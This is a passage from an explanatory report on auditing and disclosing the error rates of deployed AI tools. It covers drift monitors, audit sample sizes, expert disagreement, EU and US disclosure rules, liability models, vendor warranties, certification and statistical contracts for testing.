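An audit measures a tool's performance only for the period when the sampled cases came in. Si, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *From bedside to bench* that no clinical prediction tool is ever fully validated, because patients and medical practice keep changing. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated.

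Some monitoring software watches for changes in the cases a tool receives, such as a rise in patients' average age. It doesn't need to know the correct answers for those cases, so it is fast and inexpensive. But *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of these methods, notes that they can detect changes that don't harm a tool's overall performance. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes such measures as only weakly correlated with actual losses in performance. An alarm is a good reason to run an audit early, but it is not an estimate of the error rate.

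Regular audits detect changes in the error rate itself, but small audits detect them slowly and raise false alarms. Suppose a hospital checks 300 of a tool's decisions each month, the tool's error rate is 2%, and the hospital investigates if it finds 11 or more errors. If the error rate doubles to 4%, each monthly audit has about a two-in-three chance of detecting the change. If the rate stays at 2%, each audit still has about a 4% chance of raising a false alarm, and the chance of at least one false alarm over a year is about 40%.

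*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with many from a language model, and limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. The researchers tested the method on a question-answering model and made the questions harder partway through. Combining the labels made it possible to detect the decline in performance sooner, and false alarms stayed below the 15% target throughout. The researchers created this decline, so a gradual one might take longer to detect.

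*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) gives a small example with real data. Its monitor used correctness labels that a customer-service system already collected for training. For one company, the monitor detected a change that had caused the system's training to fail, and it raised no alarm for another company where nothing had gone wrong. Two companies are too few to show how reliable the monitor would be elsewhere.

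### Whether an audit pays for itself

There is little direct evidence on whether audits save more than they cost. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, a review of AI tools in hospitals, found that monitoring used resources but also detected problems that hospitals could correct. The evidence did not establish whether hospitals saved money overall. Lijo's AI reviewer lost far more from missed errors than it saved by checking less, but that experiment tested checking each answer before use, not auditing a sample afterwards.

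A rough calculation can help decide whether an audit is worthwhile. The clerk who believed her invoice tool was wrong 2% of the time, when the true rate was 10%, lost 500 hours over 10,000 invoices. Checking 300 invoices at 3 minutes each would have taken 15 hours and found about 30 errors, enough to show that the tool's error rate was above 5%, the rate above which checking every invoice saves time. Since 15 hours is 3% of 500, the audit is worthwhile if there is more than a 3% chance that her belief is this badly wrong. An audit is worth much less if no plausible result would change what anyone does.

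The organisation also needs to know how many errors remain after a check. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a general rule: review an answer if its chance of being wrong is greater than

error rate after review + cost of review ÷ cost of an error.

For the clerk, the second term is 3/60, or 5%. If 2% of invoices would still be wrong after she reviewed them, she should review only those with more than a 7% chance of being wrong.

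To apply this rule to individual answers, she needs a tool that indicates which answers are doubtful. Ahuja tested how much output people would have to review to keep the remaining error rate at or below 1%. If a tool gave no confidence scores, they had to review everything. If it cited its sources and stated its confidence, they had to review 49%, although the remaining error rate exceeded 1% in 3 of 20 set-ups. He chose the confidence threshold using half the cases and tested it on the other half. Choosing the threshold with hindsight would have reduced the share to review to 40%, but reviewers could not count on that in practice.

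### When no audit can settle the rate

An audit can't measure errors if the right answers never become known. Suppose a bank's tool approves 700 of 1,000 loan applicants and rejects the other 300. Of the 700 approved, 35 fail to repay, but nobody knows how many of the 300 would have repaid. The tool's total error rate could therefore be anywhere from 3.5% to 33.5%, and checking more records of past loans won't narrow the range. The bank could estimate the rate by lending to a random sample of the applicants the tool rejected, if it was willing to risk the money. In other cases even an experiment won't help. For example, it may never be possible to establish whether a person or an AI wrote an anonymous article.

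Experts may also disagree about the right answer. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by doctors on whether AI answers to health questions met particular criteria. The doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and 77% of all their judgements were favourable. Typically, two doctors judged each case. If exactly two had judged every case, the failure rate would be about 12% counting only answers that both rejected, and 34% counting answers that at least one rejected. A larger sample would make both figures more precise, but it wouldn't show which was the true error rate.

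Replacing the strictest or most lenient doctors would hardly help, because consistent differences between doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, and most of the variation was specific to the case. Averaging the doctors' views would give a single figure but conceal the disagreement. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) makes this point about bone marrow samples, where trained pathologists can disagree enough to change a diagnosis. A tool that matches the majority's labels 94% of the time is not necessarily right about 94% of patients. An organisation whose experts disagree can report the share of disputed cases and the error rate under each standard.

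Graders sometimes disagree because they have poor information, which an organisation can improve. In HealthBench, the odds that doctors would disagree were more than twice as high when a question was ambiguous or lacked context, but no higher when the medical evidence was uncertain. Giving graders the full case history should therefore reduce disagreement, though probably not by much, since missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

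## Disclosure rules, liability and contracts

An organisation usually audits a tool only after buying it. Lawmakers have tried to give buyers accuracy figures earlier by making vendors disclose them. The main rules differ in which figure they require, whose data it comes from and who checks it.

| Rule | What the provider must disclose | Whose data | Who checks | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
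| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Expected accuracy of high-risk systems | The provider's | Often only the provider, before sale | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation | The platform's | Independent auditors, for the largest platforms | In force |
| US health IT rule HTI-1 | Test results for predictive tools, among 31 items | The developer's, plus outside results if available | Certifiers check that the items are available | Ends within weeks |
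| US medical device rules | Evidence of performance, for devices that need review | The manufacturer's | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), before sale | In force, with exemptions |

### Europe's two rules

The AI Act covers *high-risk* systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and medicine. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, along with the metrics used and any foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy. A vendor that knew its X-ray software did badly on images from portable scanners would have to disclose that.

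The provider can still largely choose the accuracy measure, and it doesn't have to test the system at the buyer's site. For most high-risk systems outside regulated products, it also assesses its own compliance, although regulators can investigate later. The instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, so a job applicant or patient may never see them.

None of this applies yet. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved amendments (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)), and the Council of the EU gave final approval later that month (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)). Under the amendments, the rules will apply to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

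The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the matching requirement. The first such standard came out in October 2026, but it covers quality management, and the others are unfinished. Raposo complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendments mainly provided more time and left an overly demanding law in place. Researchers can't study compliance with the accuracy rules until those rules take effect.

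The Digital Services Act already requires online platforms, except small ones, to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, but it doesn't define the error rate. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must break these indicators down by language and pay for a yearly independent audit.

A platform could therefore count as errors only the removals that users successfully appeal. Its reported rate would miss wrongful removals that nobody appeals, just as ShotSpotter's misses errors that police don't complain about. It would also leave out harmful posts that the software failed to remove, and an auditor who checks only the platform's arithmetic would still confirm the rate.

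### An American label that lasted two years

In the United States, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies patient-record software. Its HTI-1 rule required developers to provide information about the predictive tools they supplied with that software, such as sepsis alerts. The deadline was 31 December 2024, and users had to be able to access a plain-language description from within the software (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024). The 31 required items included who funded the tool, what data it was trained on, how its developer validated it and how well it performed (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the result to a nutrition label.

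The developer had to report results on test data from the same source as its training data, but for data from elsewhere it could state that no results were available. A hospital could therefore learn that nobody had validated a tool externally, but the rule didn't require anyone to validate it. Certifiers checked that the information was available to users but didn't measure the tool's error rate themselves.

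On 28 October 2026, ONC published a new rule, HTI-5, that removes these labels. Most of the rule takes effect 60 days after publication, and the rest on 1 January 2027 (ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026)). ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria. It ultimately removed only 14 (Landi's *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (2026)), but it still dropped the labels.

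According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC justified its proposal to end the requirement by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The first reason deserves some weight, since a label that nobody uses is a waste of money. But the requirement had applied for only about a year by then, which is very little time to show a benefit to patients.

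The FDA's rules cover some of the same software. US law exempts certain decision-support tools from medical device rules if a doctor can independently review the basis for the tool's recommendations. In non-binding guidance, the FDA recommends that the makers of exempt tools describe their data and validation results. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for the exemption, so the vendor of our X-ray tool would normally have to submit evidence to the FDA before selling it.

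The FDA may see more evidence about a medical AI device than buyers do. *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined public summaries for 130 AI devices. For 126 of them, the reported evidence came only from past cases, and 93 summaries did not report evaluation at more than one site. Some manufacturers may have done more testing than the summaries show, but a hospital could not have known this from reading them.

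### What more disclosure would cost

*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that HTI-5 will save an estimated $1.55 billion in total. That figure also covers the 14 removed criteria, so the AI labels account for only part of it. Disclosure also costs more per customer for vendors with fewer customers. A $200,000 validation study adds $2,000 per customer for a vendor with 100 hospitals, but $40,000 for a vendor with five. A demanding rule could therefore drive out a small vendor with a better tool.

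A long disclosure can also go unread. A doctor with a few minutes for each patient won't study 31 items. In the experiments described earlier, stated accuracy had little effect on how far people followed a tool. But accuracy labels did help people choose between tools, so a purchasing committee that reads a label once, before signing a contract, may benefit more from it than a doctor who could open it every day.

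A rule that makes vendors publish their test results, but doesn't make them test, can discourage testing. Suppose a vendor thinks an outside test is equally likely to show an error rate of 3% or 9%, and buyers presume 6% if there is no test. If the vendor must publish the result, a good one lowers the presumed rate by 3 points and a bad one raises it by 3. If each point is worth the same to the vendor, it gains nothing on average and has to pay for the test, so it doesn't run one. Without the rule, it could run the test and hide a bad result, as long as buyers didn't become suspicious. Lawmakers can avoid this by requiring the test as well as its publication. They can also require the vendor to register its test plan in advance, so that it can't run several tests and publish only the best result.

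### Lopsided errors as a warning sign

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) propose starting with a small disclosure and asking for more only if that disclosure looks suspicious. They treat the public as the principal and the organisations that build and use decision algorithms as its agents. These agents may work hardest to reduce the errors that hurt them. For example, a lender loses money when a borrower defaults but bears little of the harm when it refuses someone who would have repaid.

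Under their proposal, an organisation making socially important decisions would publish an *error profile* showing how often it wrongly grants and wrongly refuses a benefit, both overall and for each major social group. An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. In their example, a tool with a 10% error rate overall is wrong 3% of the time for one group and 35% for another, which is possible if the first group makes up about 78% of cases.

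If one kind of error greatly outnumbers the other without an evident social reason, or if groups fare very differently, a legal presumption would require the organisation to disclose more, such as the characteristics of its training data and its main design choices. The organisation could rebut this presumption by justifying the pattern.

Companies often object that disclosure would expose trade secrets. Cofone and Strandburg reply that an error profile reveals how well a tool works without revealing how to build it. They accept that secrecy can protect investment in a very accurate tool, but see little worth protecting in a poor one. For tools in between, a regulator could see details withheld from competitors.

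The other common objection to disclosure is that people would use the information to game the system. Cofone and Strandburg argue that accurate tests are usually hard to game. Their example is a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. Few uncommitted applicants would fake five years of volunteering at ten hours a week, while many would fake a single ten-hour stint, which is a poor test of devotion even if nobody games it. They concede that gaming can be a problem for moderately accurate tools, and that secrecy is sometimes the best choice.

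The claim that an error profile can never help anyone cheat is probably too strong. If a bank published its fraud detector's miss rate for each type of payment, criminals would learn which type to use. The bank could avoid this by publishing only overall rates and giving the detailed ones to a regulator.

### When unequal errors are right

Cofone and Strandburg also recognise that some imbalances are desirable. They mention criminal trials, where convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one, and food stamps, where refusing a family in need is worse than helping one that doesn't qualify. Their proposal can be tested on food stamps with invented numbers and the assumption that a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm as a wrongful approval.

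| | Lopsided system | Balanced system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 100 | 400 |
| Wrongful approvals | 900 | 400 |
| Total errors | 1,000 | 800 |
| Total harm | 1,400 | 2,400 |

The lopsided system makes more errors but does much less harm. Its agency could rebut the presumption by explaining that mistaken refusals do more harm than mistaken approvals. It wouldn't have to establish the exact ratio of those harms, because the lopsided system is better whenever that ratio is above about 1.7.

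The balanced system is the harder case, because a regulator looking only for imbalance would miss it. Cofone and Strandburg partly deal with this by asking organisations to justify departures from a *socially appropriate* imbalance. This works only if someone decides roughly what the imbalance should be before seeing the results. Otherwise an agency could choose a ratio of harms to excuse its own errors.

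A regulator also has to allow for the base rate. At a base rate of 1%, the tool in this report's first table raised 495 false alarms and missed only 10 cases, although nobody designed it to favour one error over the other. Cofone and Strandburg cite findings that between 99.4% and 99.9% of predictions by the policing software PredPol were false positives, and blame police departments that complain about missed crimes but not about false alarms. That may be part of the explanation. But if crimes occurred in only one in 10,000 of the places and times assessed, 99.8% of the alarms from a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity as ours would also be false.

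Often nobody knows the true error rates. Cofone and Strandburg would treat an organisation's failure to produce even an estimate as a warning sign, and they suggest that regulators could ban the tool until one exists. They would also require the organisation to disclose how it made the estimate and how representative its test data were. This would help, but the estimate could still be as far from the true rate at a particular site as Epic's sepsis figures were in Michigan.

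### Making the operator or the developer pay

A developer has more reason to care about its tool's errors if it has to pay for them. The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software, make manufacturers liable for certain harms from defective products even if nobody proves negligence. The rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

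De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model the choice between operator liability and developer liability. The operator decides whether to use an AI system and whether to check its advice, but can't observe how much the developer chooses to invest in accuracy.

Suppose an engineering firm asks an AI system whether cheaper designs are safe, and half of them are. Any design the firm uses earns it 10, but an unsafe one also does 30 of harm to other people and 2 to the firm's reputation. The AI's analysis is sound 60% of the time and otherwise no better than a coin toss. A check costs 1 and exposes four out of five unsound analyses, in which case the firm abandons the design.

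Out of 100 recommendations to go ahead, 60 are sound and 40 are guesses, half of which are wrong. If the firm is liable, it checks them all, because checking raises its average payoff per 100 recommendations from 360 to 452. If the developer is liable, the firm doesn't check, because checking would lower its payoff from 960 to 572.

| Per 100 recommendations to go ahead | Firm liable | Developer liable, same AI | Developer liable, AI sound 90% of the time |
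|---|---|---|---|
| Does the firm check? | Yes | No | No |
| Designs that go ahead | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Unsafe designs built | 4 | 20 | 5 |
| Net value to society | 452 | 360 | 840, less the cost of improving the AI |

Developer liability causes more harm if the AI stays the same, but it also gives the developer a reason to improve the AI. If the AI's analysis were sound 90% of the time, the developer would save 450 in compensation. If the firm were liable instead, the developer would have no reason to improve the AI, because the firm couldn't see the improvement and wouldn't pay more for it.

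Developer liability is therefore better in this example if the improvement costs less than 388. If it costs between 388 and 450, the developer still makes the improvement, but society would be better off if the firm were liable and checked. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that operator liability is worthwhile only when it leads to checks that matter, and that the best rule can change as AI improves. In this example, once the AI is sound 90% of the time, even a liable firm is better off not checking.

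Shifting liability to the developer can also make people use AI less. Suppose a doctor would suffer badly if a mistake damaged her reputation. If the developer pays the compensation, she may realise that she'll have too little reason to check the AI's advice, and that an unchecked mistake could still ruin her reputation. She may then avoid a risky treatment that she would have chosen, after checking the advice, if she had been liable herself.

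A court could instead make the operator liable unless he had checked the AI's output. De Chiara and colleagues find that pure operator liability is best in fewer situations when this option is available. But the court would need proof that the operator had checked, and a doctor's two-second glance leaves much the same record as a careful look.

### Liability when users trust a tool too much

*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) starts from the result that, if users know how accurate a tool is, making them fully liable leads to the right amount of effort from users and the right investment by the developer. The developer invests because liable users will pay more for a tool that makes fewer costly mistakes. In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, by contrast, buyers can't see accuracy, so they have no reason to pay for it. Disclosing an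 error rate that buyers could trust would therefore give developers some of the same incentive to improve accuracy as developer liability does, without weakening the operator's reason to check the tool's output.

Obidzinski and Oytana then consider users who misjudge a tool's error rate. Suppose a tool is wrong 10% of the time, but its user believes it is wrong 2% of the time. She thinks her own effort will prevent only a fifth as much harm as it really would. If the cost of effort rises with the square of effort, she makes a fifth of the effort she should.

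A user's mistake about the error rate can also weaken the developer's incentive to improve the tool. If she always assumes the error rate is a fifth of its true value, an improvement from 10% to 5% looks to her like one from 2% to 1%. She pays for a 1-point improvement instead of a 5-point one, so the developer invests too little. In other cases, users overestimate how much an improvement is worth, and the developer invests too much.

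Making the developer pay part of the damages sometimes helps. If each side bore half, the user's effort would immediately fall from a fifth of the right level to a tenth. The change is worthwhile only if it improves the developer's choice of accuracy, or the user's response to that choice, enough to offset the drop in effort. Correcting the user's belief would address both problems directly, if that were possible.

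Neither model includes a jury, which may judge a doctor by what the AI advised. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), US adults imagined they were jurors judging a radiologist accused of missing a brain bleed or lung cancer. They were more likely to side against the radiologist if an AI had found the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. They were generally more lenient when given information about the AI's error rates.

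That response makes sense. If 85% of a tool's alarms are false, as in the clinic with a 1% base rate, a radiologist who dismisses an alarm may well be acting reasonably, even if the alarm turns out to be correct. A radiologist who expects jurors to see the false alarm rate also has less reason to follow every alarm just to protect himself. But the participants read short descriptions and decided alone, while a real jury hears experts from both sides and discusses the case.

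### Warranties that bad vendors can't afford

A buyer and a vendor can also agree on their own penalty for errors. In the earlier X-ray software example, a hospital couldn't distinguish tools with error rates of 2%, 6% and 12%, so only the worst one sold. Suppose vendor A, which has the best tool, offers a warranty. Every year, independent graders will check 300 random scans, and the vendor will pay the hospital $5,000 for each error the graders find.

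Vendor A's tool is worth $100,000 a year to the hospital, which also expects about $30,000 in warranty payments. It will therefore pay up to $130,000 for the two together. At that price, the other vendors would lose money by offering the same warranty:

| Vendor | True error rate | Expected warranty payments | Cost of supplying the tool | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | $30,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
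| B | 6% | $90,000 | $55,000 | −$15,000 |
| C | 12% | $180,000 | $10,000 | −$60,000 |

The hospital can now infer that a vendor offering this warranty has the best tool, but only if the payment per error is at least $3,750. If the payment were smaller, vendor B could profitably copy the offer.

Warranties have their own agency problems. The hospital also affects the error rate, for example by using an old scanner or changing the alarm threshold. It would take less care if the vendor paid for every mistake. The vendor will want exclusions for such cases, and enough exclusions can make the warranty worthless. A small vendor might also go bankrupt before paying.

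Some companies already promise to cover certain losses. De Chiara and colleagues describe Microsoft's promise to protect paying customers whom copyright owners sue over material its AI generated. The promise doesn't cover ordinary wrong answers. Their model suggests that such a promise can encourage customers to use the AI and give Microsoft a reason to invest in preventing infringements.

### Certificates and repeated attempts

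Third-party certification spreads the cost of testing across many buyers. If a test costs $60,000 and 60 hospitals rely on it, that is $1,000 each. But a certificate that only records a pass doesn't show whether a tool's error rate is 1% or 4.9%. It may also cover something other than accuracy, as the EU's new quality management standard does. Even a certificate based on a good accuracy test applies only to the version and the kinds of cases that the certifier tested.

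The vendor usually chooses and pays the certifier, and may be able to try again if its tool fails. Suppose certifiers test a tool on 300 cases and pass it if it makes no more than 15 errors. A tool with a true error rate of 6% has a little over a one-in-four chance of passing. If its vendor can go to four certifiers and publish only the best result, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 70%.

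### Letting the vendor choose its test

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to discourage makers from submitting bad products for testing. Its main example is a drug company that knows more than the regulator about whether its drug works. If the standard of proof is too low compared with the profit from approval, companies will pay for trials of drugs they expect to be useless, hoping to pass by luck.

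In their *statistical contract*, the principal offers a menu of payment rules. The agent pays a fee to enter and chooses a rule before the test. Every rule on the menu has to satisfy one condition:

average payment to an agent with a bad product ≤ entry fee.

If the average payment for a bad product is no more than the entry fee, an agent that knows its product is bad can't expect to profit from entering. To set such payments, the principal needs to know how likely each test result would be for a bad product, but not how many bad products there are. The payment divided by the fee is what statisticians call an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that averages no more than 1 when the product is bad.

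Suppose a hospital considers a tool bad if it is wrong at least 5% of the time. A vendor pays $10,000 to enter, and independent graders check the tool on 100 random cases from the hospital. The vendor chooses one of two rules:

- The strict rule pays $60,000 if the tool makes no more than one error.
- The lenient rule pays $38,000 if it makes no more than three.

The payments are the vendor's reward for supplying the tool. To keep the example simple, assume that supplying it costs nothing extra. After the entry fee, the vendor's average profit is:

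| True error rate | Strict rule | Lenient rule | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $34,100 | $27,300 | Strict |
| 3% | $1,700 | $14,600 | Lenient |
| 5% | −$7,800 | −$200 | Stay out |
| 10% | −$10,000 | −$9,700 | Stay out |

The vendor's choice gives the hospital information before anyone checks a case. A vendor that picks the strict rule probably has a tool with an error rate close to 1%, and one that stays out probably has a bad tool. A vendor with a bad tool doesn't gain by trying repeatedly, because it pays the fee each time and loses money on average.

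This works only if vendors know their own error rates. A vendor that mistakenly believes its tool is wrong 1% of the time will choose the strict rule in good faith and usually lose its fee. A small vendor with a good tool may also stay out because it can't afford to lose $10,000 through bad luck.

The hospital also has to consider what a pass is worth to a vendor outside the contract. A vendor with a 5% error rate has about a 26% chance of passing under the lenient rule and would lose $200 on average by entering. It would still enter if advertising a pass would earn it more than about $800 from other hospitals. The hospital could keep this vendor out by raising the fee, lowering the payment or forbidding it to advertise the result.
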